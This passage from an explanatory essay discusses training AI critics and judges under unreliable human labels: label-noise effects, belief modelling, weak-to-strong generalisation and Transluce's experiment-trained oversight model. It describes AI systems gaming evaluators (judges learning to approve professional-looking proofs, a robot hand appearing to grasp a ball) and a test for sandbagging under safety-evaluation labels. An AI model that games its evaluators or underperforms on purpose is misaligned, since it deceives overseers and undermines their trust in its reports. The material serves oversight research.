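A critic could help people judge outputs they don't understand, but training one usually relies on people who do. Reasoning judges learn mainly from labels that record the right verdict. The label for the forty-page proof comes from someone who may not be able to follow it. The human explanations used for rationale consistency may also come from people who don't understand the output, and criteria written by people only partly avoid this problem.

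The damage from bad labels depends on the kind of errors they contain. Suppose labels for difficult proofs are right 60% of the time. With the usual rewards of +1 and −1, a judge with perfect verdicts would earn an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the labellers' mistakes are random, no judge can predict them, so correct verdicts remain the best strategy and the errors only slow learning. But if labellers always approve proofs that look professional, a judge that learns to do the same can earn a reward of 1. Training then favours this judge over the perfect one, along with whatever written reasons lead to its verdicts.

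Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe the problem as a difference between what an output is like and what a person believes about it. In simplified notation, the output's true value $G$ and the person's feedback $\hat G$ are

$$G = \sum_k \lambda_k R_k, \qquad \hat G = \sum_k \epsilon_k R_k$$

where $\lambda_k$ is how far the output has feature $k$, $\epsilon_k$ is how far the person believes it does, and $R_k$ is how much the person values that feature. The salty-sea reply breaks the word limit, so for obeying the limit $\lambda$ is 0. A labeller who trusts the phrase "in exactly twenty words" has $\epsilon = 1$. If obeying the limit is worth 3 points, the feedback is 3 points too high.

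Human evaluators can reward behaviour that only looks correct. In a 2017 experiment that Lang and Forré cite, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes rewarded the hand when it was between the camera and the ball, because this looked like a grasp. Lang and Forré propose modelling what evaluators believe, so that training treats their feedback as approval of the grasp they thought they saw. Their results are theoretical. To apply the method to a forty-page proof, a developer would need to know which false beliefs the evaluators held about the proof.

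### Learning from tasks with known answers

One way to avoid unreliable labels is to train the judge on tasks where a program can check the answer, and hope that what it learns also works on other tasks. Yang and colleagues call such tasks the most direct way to get feedback on a large scale. They warn that rewards become more prone to shared errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence.

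Some evidence suggests that critics can transfer to tasks they weren't trained on. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, a critic trained only on programming tasks scored 64.3% on 350 response pairs from JudgeBench, competitive with stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But that is only 14 points better than guessing, and JudgeBench contains only checkable questions, so the result shows transfer from one kind of checkable task to others. CriticGPT was also trained on code, and it found faults in answers that mostly weren't code, though people decided whether those faults were real.

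Skill at solving checkable problems doesn't guarantee skill at checking solutions to them. In a 2025 study by Sinha and others, cited by Recchia and colleagues, language models often failed to show that subtly wrong programs were wrong, even for problems the models could solve from scratch.

Developers can use planted errors to test a judge and to help train one. The labels are reliable even if most reviewers would miss the errors. However, McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted bugs differed considerably from the ones that models make.

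### Learning from weaker supervisors

Another approach accepts that labels will be imperfect. Collin Burns and colleagues studied weak-to-strong generalisation by training a capable model on labels from a less capable one, which stood in for future human supervisors. They measured whether the capable model became more accurate than its supervisor. The capable model can do so if it can already tell good proofs from bad and only needs the labels to indicate which distinction matters.

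The approach should work best when the supervisor's errors are random. If the supervisor always approves professional-looking proofs, the capable model may learn that preference because it is good at spotting patterns. The labels alone give no indication that the pattern is a mistake.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a capable model learn from a weaker model's critiques instead of its labels, because weak supervisors may be unable to reliably make final judgements on complex outputs. A supervisor that can't decide whether a whole proof is correct might still notice that page 12 uses a term before defining it. The method would then have to stop the capable model from learning to fix only the faults the supervisor notices.

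### An oversight model trained on experiments

In July 2026, the AI research organisation Transluce published *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026), which proposes getting labels from experiments instead of people. The plan is to train a model to answer questions about another AI system, called the subject model, such as whether the subject model has objectives it wouldn't disclose, and whether its chain of thought produces its answers or only rationalises them.

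The oversight model would first turn a question into a Python program that runs an experiment on the subject model. One example tests for sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly in an evaluation. The program creates coding tasks and gives each one to the subject model twice, once with a label saying it is a safety evaluation and once without. Another language model rates the skill of each reply from 0 to 10, and the program reports whether the average drops by more than 1.5 points when the label is present.

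To train the oversight model, Transluce would run many varied programs of this kind and have the model predict some of their results from the others. After training, someone could ask it for a kind of task on which the drop exceeds 1.5 points, then run the program to check the answer. Later stages would use reinforcement learning on questions with checkable results, then teach the model to answer in ordinary language.

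Running a program settles what its output is, which is why Steinhardt writes that the training data "can never be 'wrong'", but the output may not answer the overseer's question. In the sandbagging example, the result depends on ratings by Qwen3-32B, so if that model overrates confident replies, the program's output will reflect that error. The drop might also have a cause other than sandbagging, such as more cautious replies under a safety label.

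The plan would not require a human verdict on each example, and a person could check an answer by running code, much as the reviewer of the 3,000-line program could try the suspicious path. It suits questions about how a model behaves under different conditions. Checking a particular forty-page proof would still require an experiment whose result depends on whether the proof is correct. Transluce divided the plan into stages, each with a test of progress, and presented it as a research vision that may change as the work proceeds.
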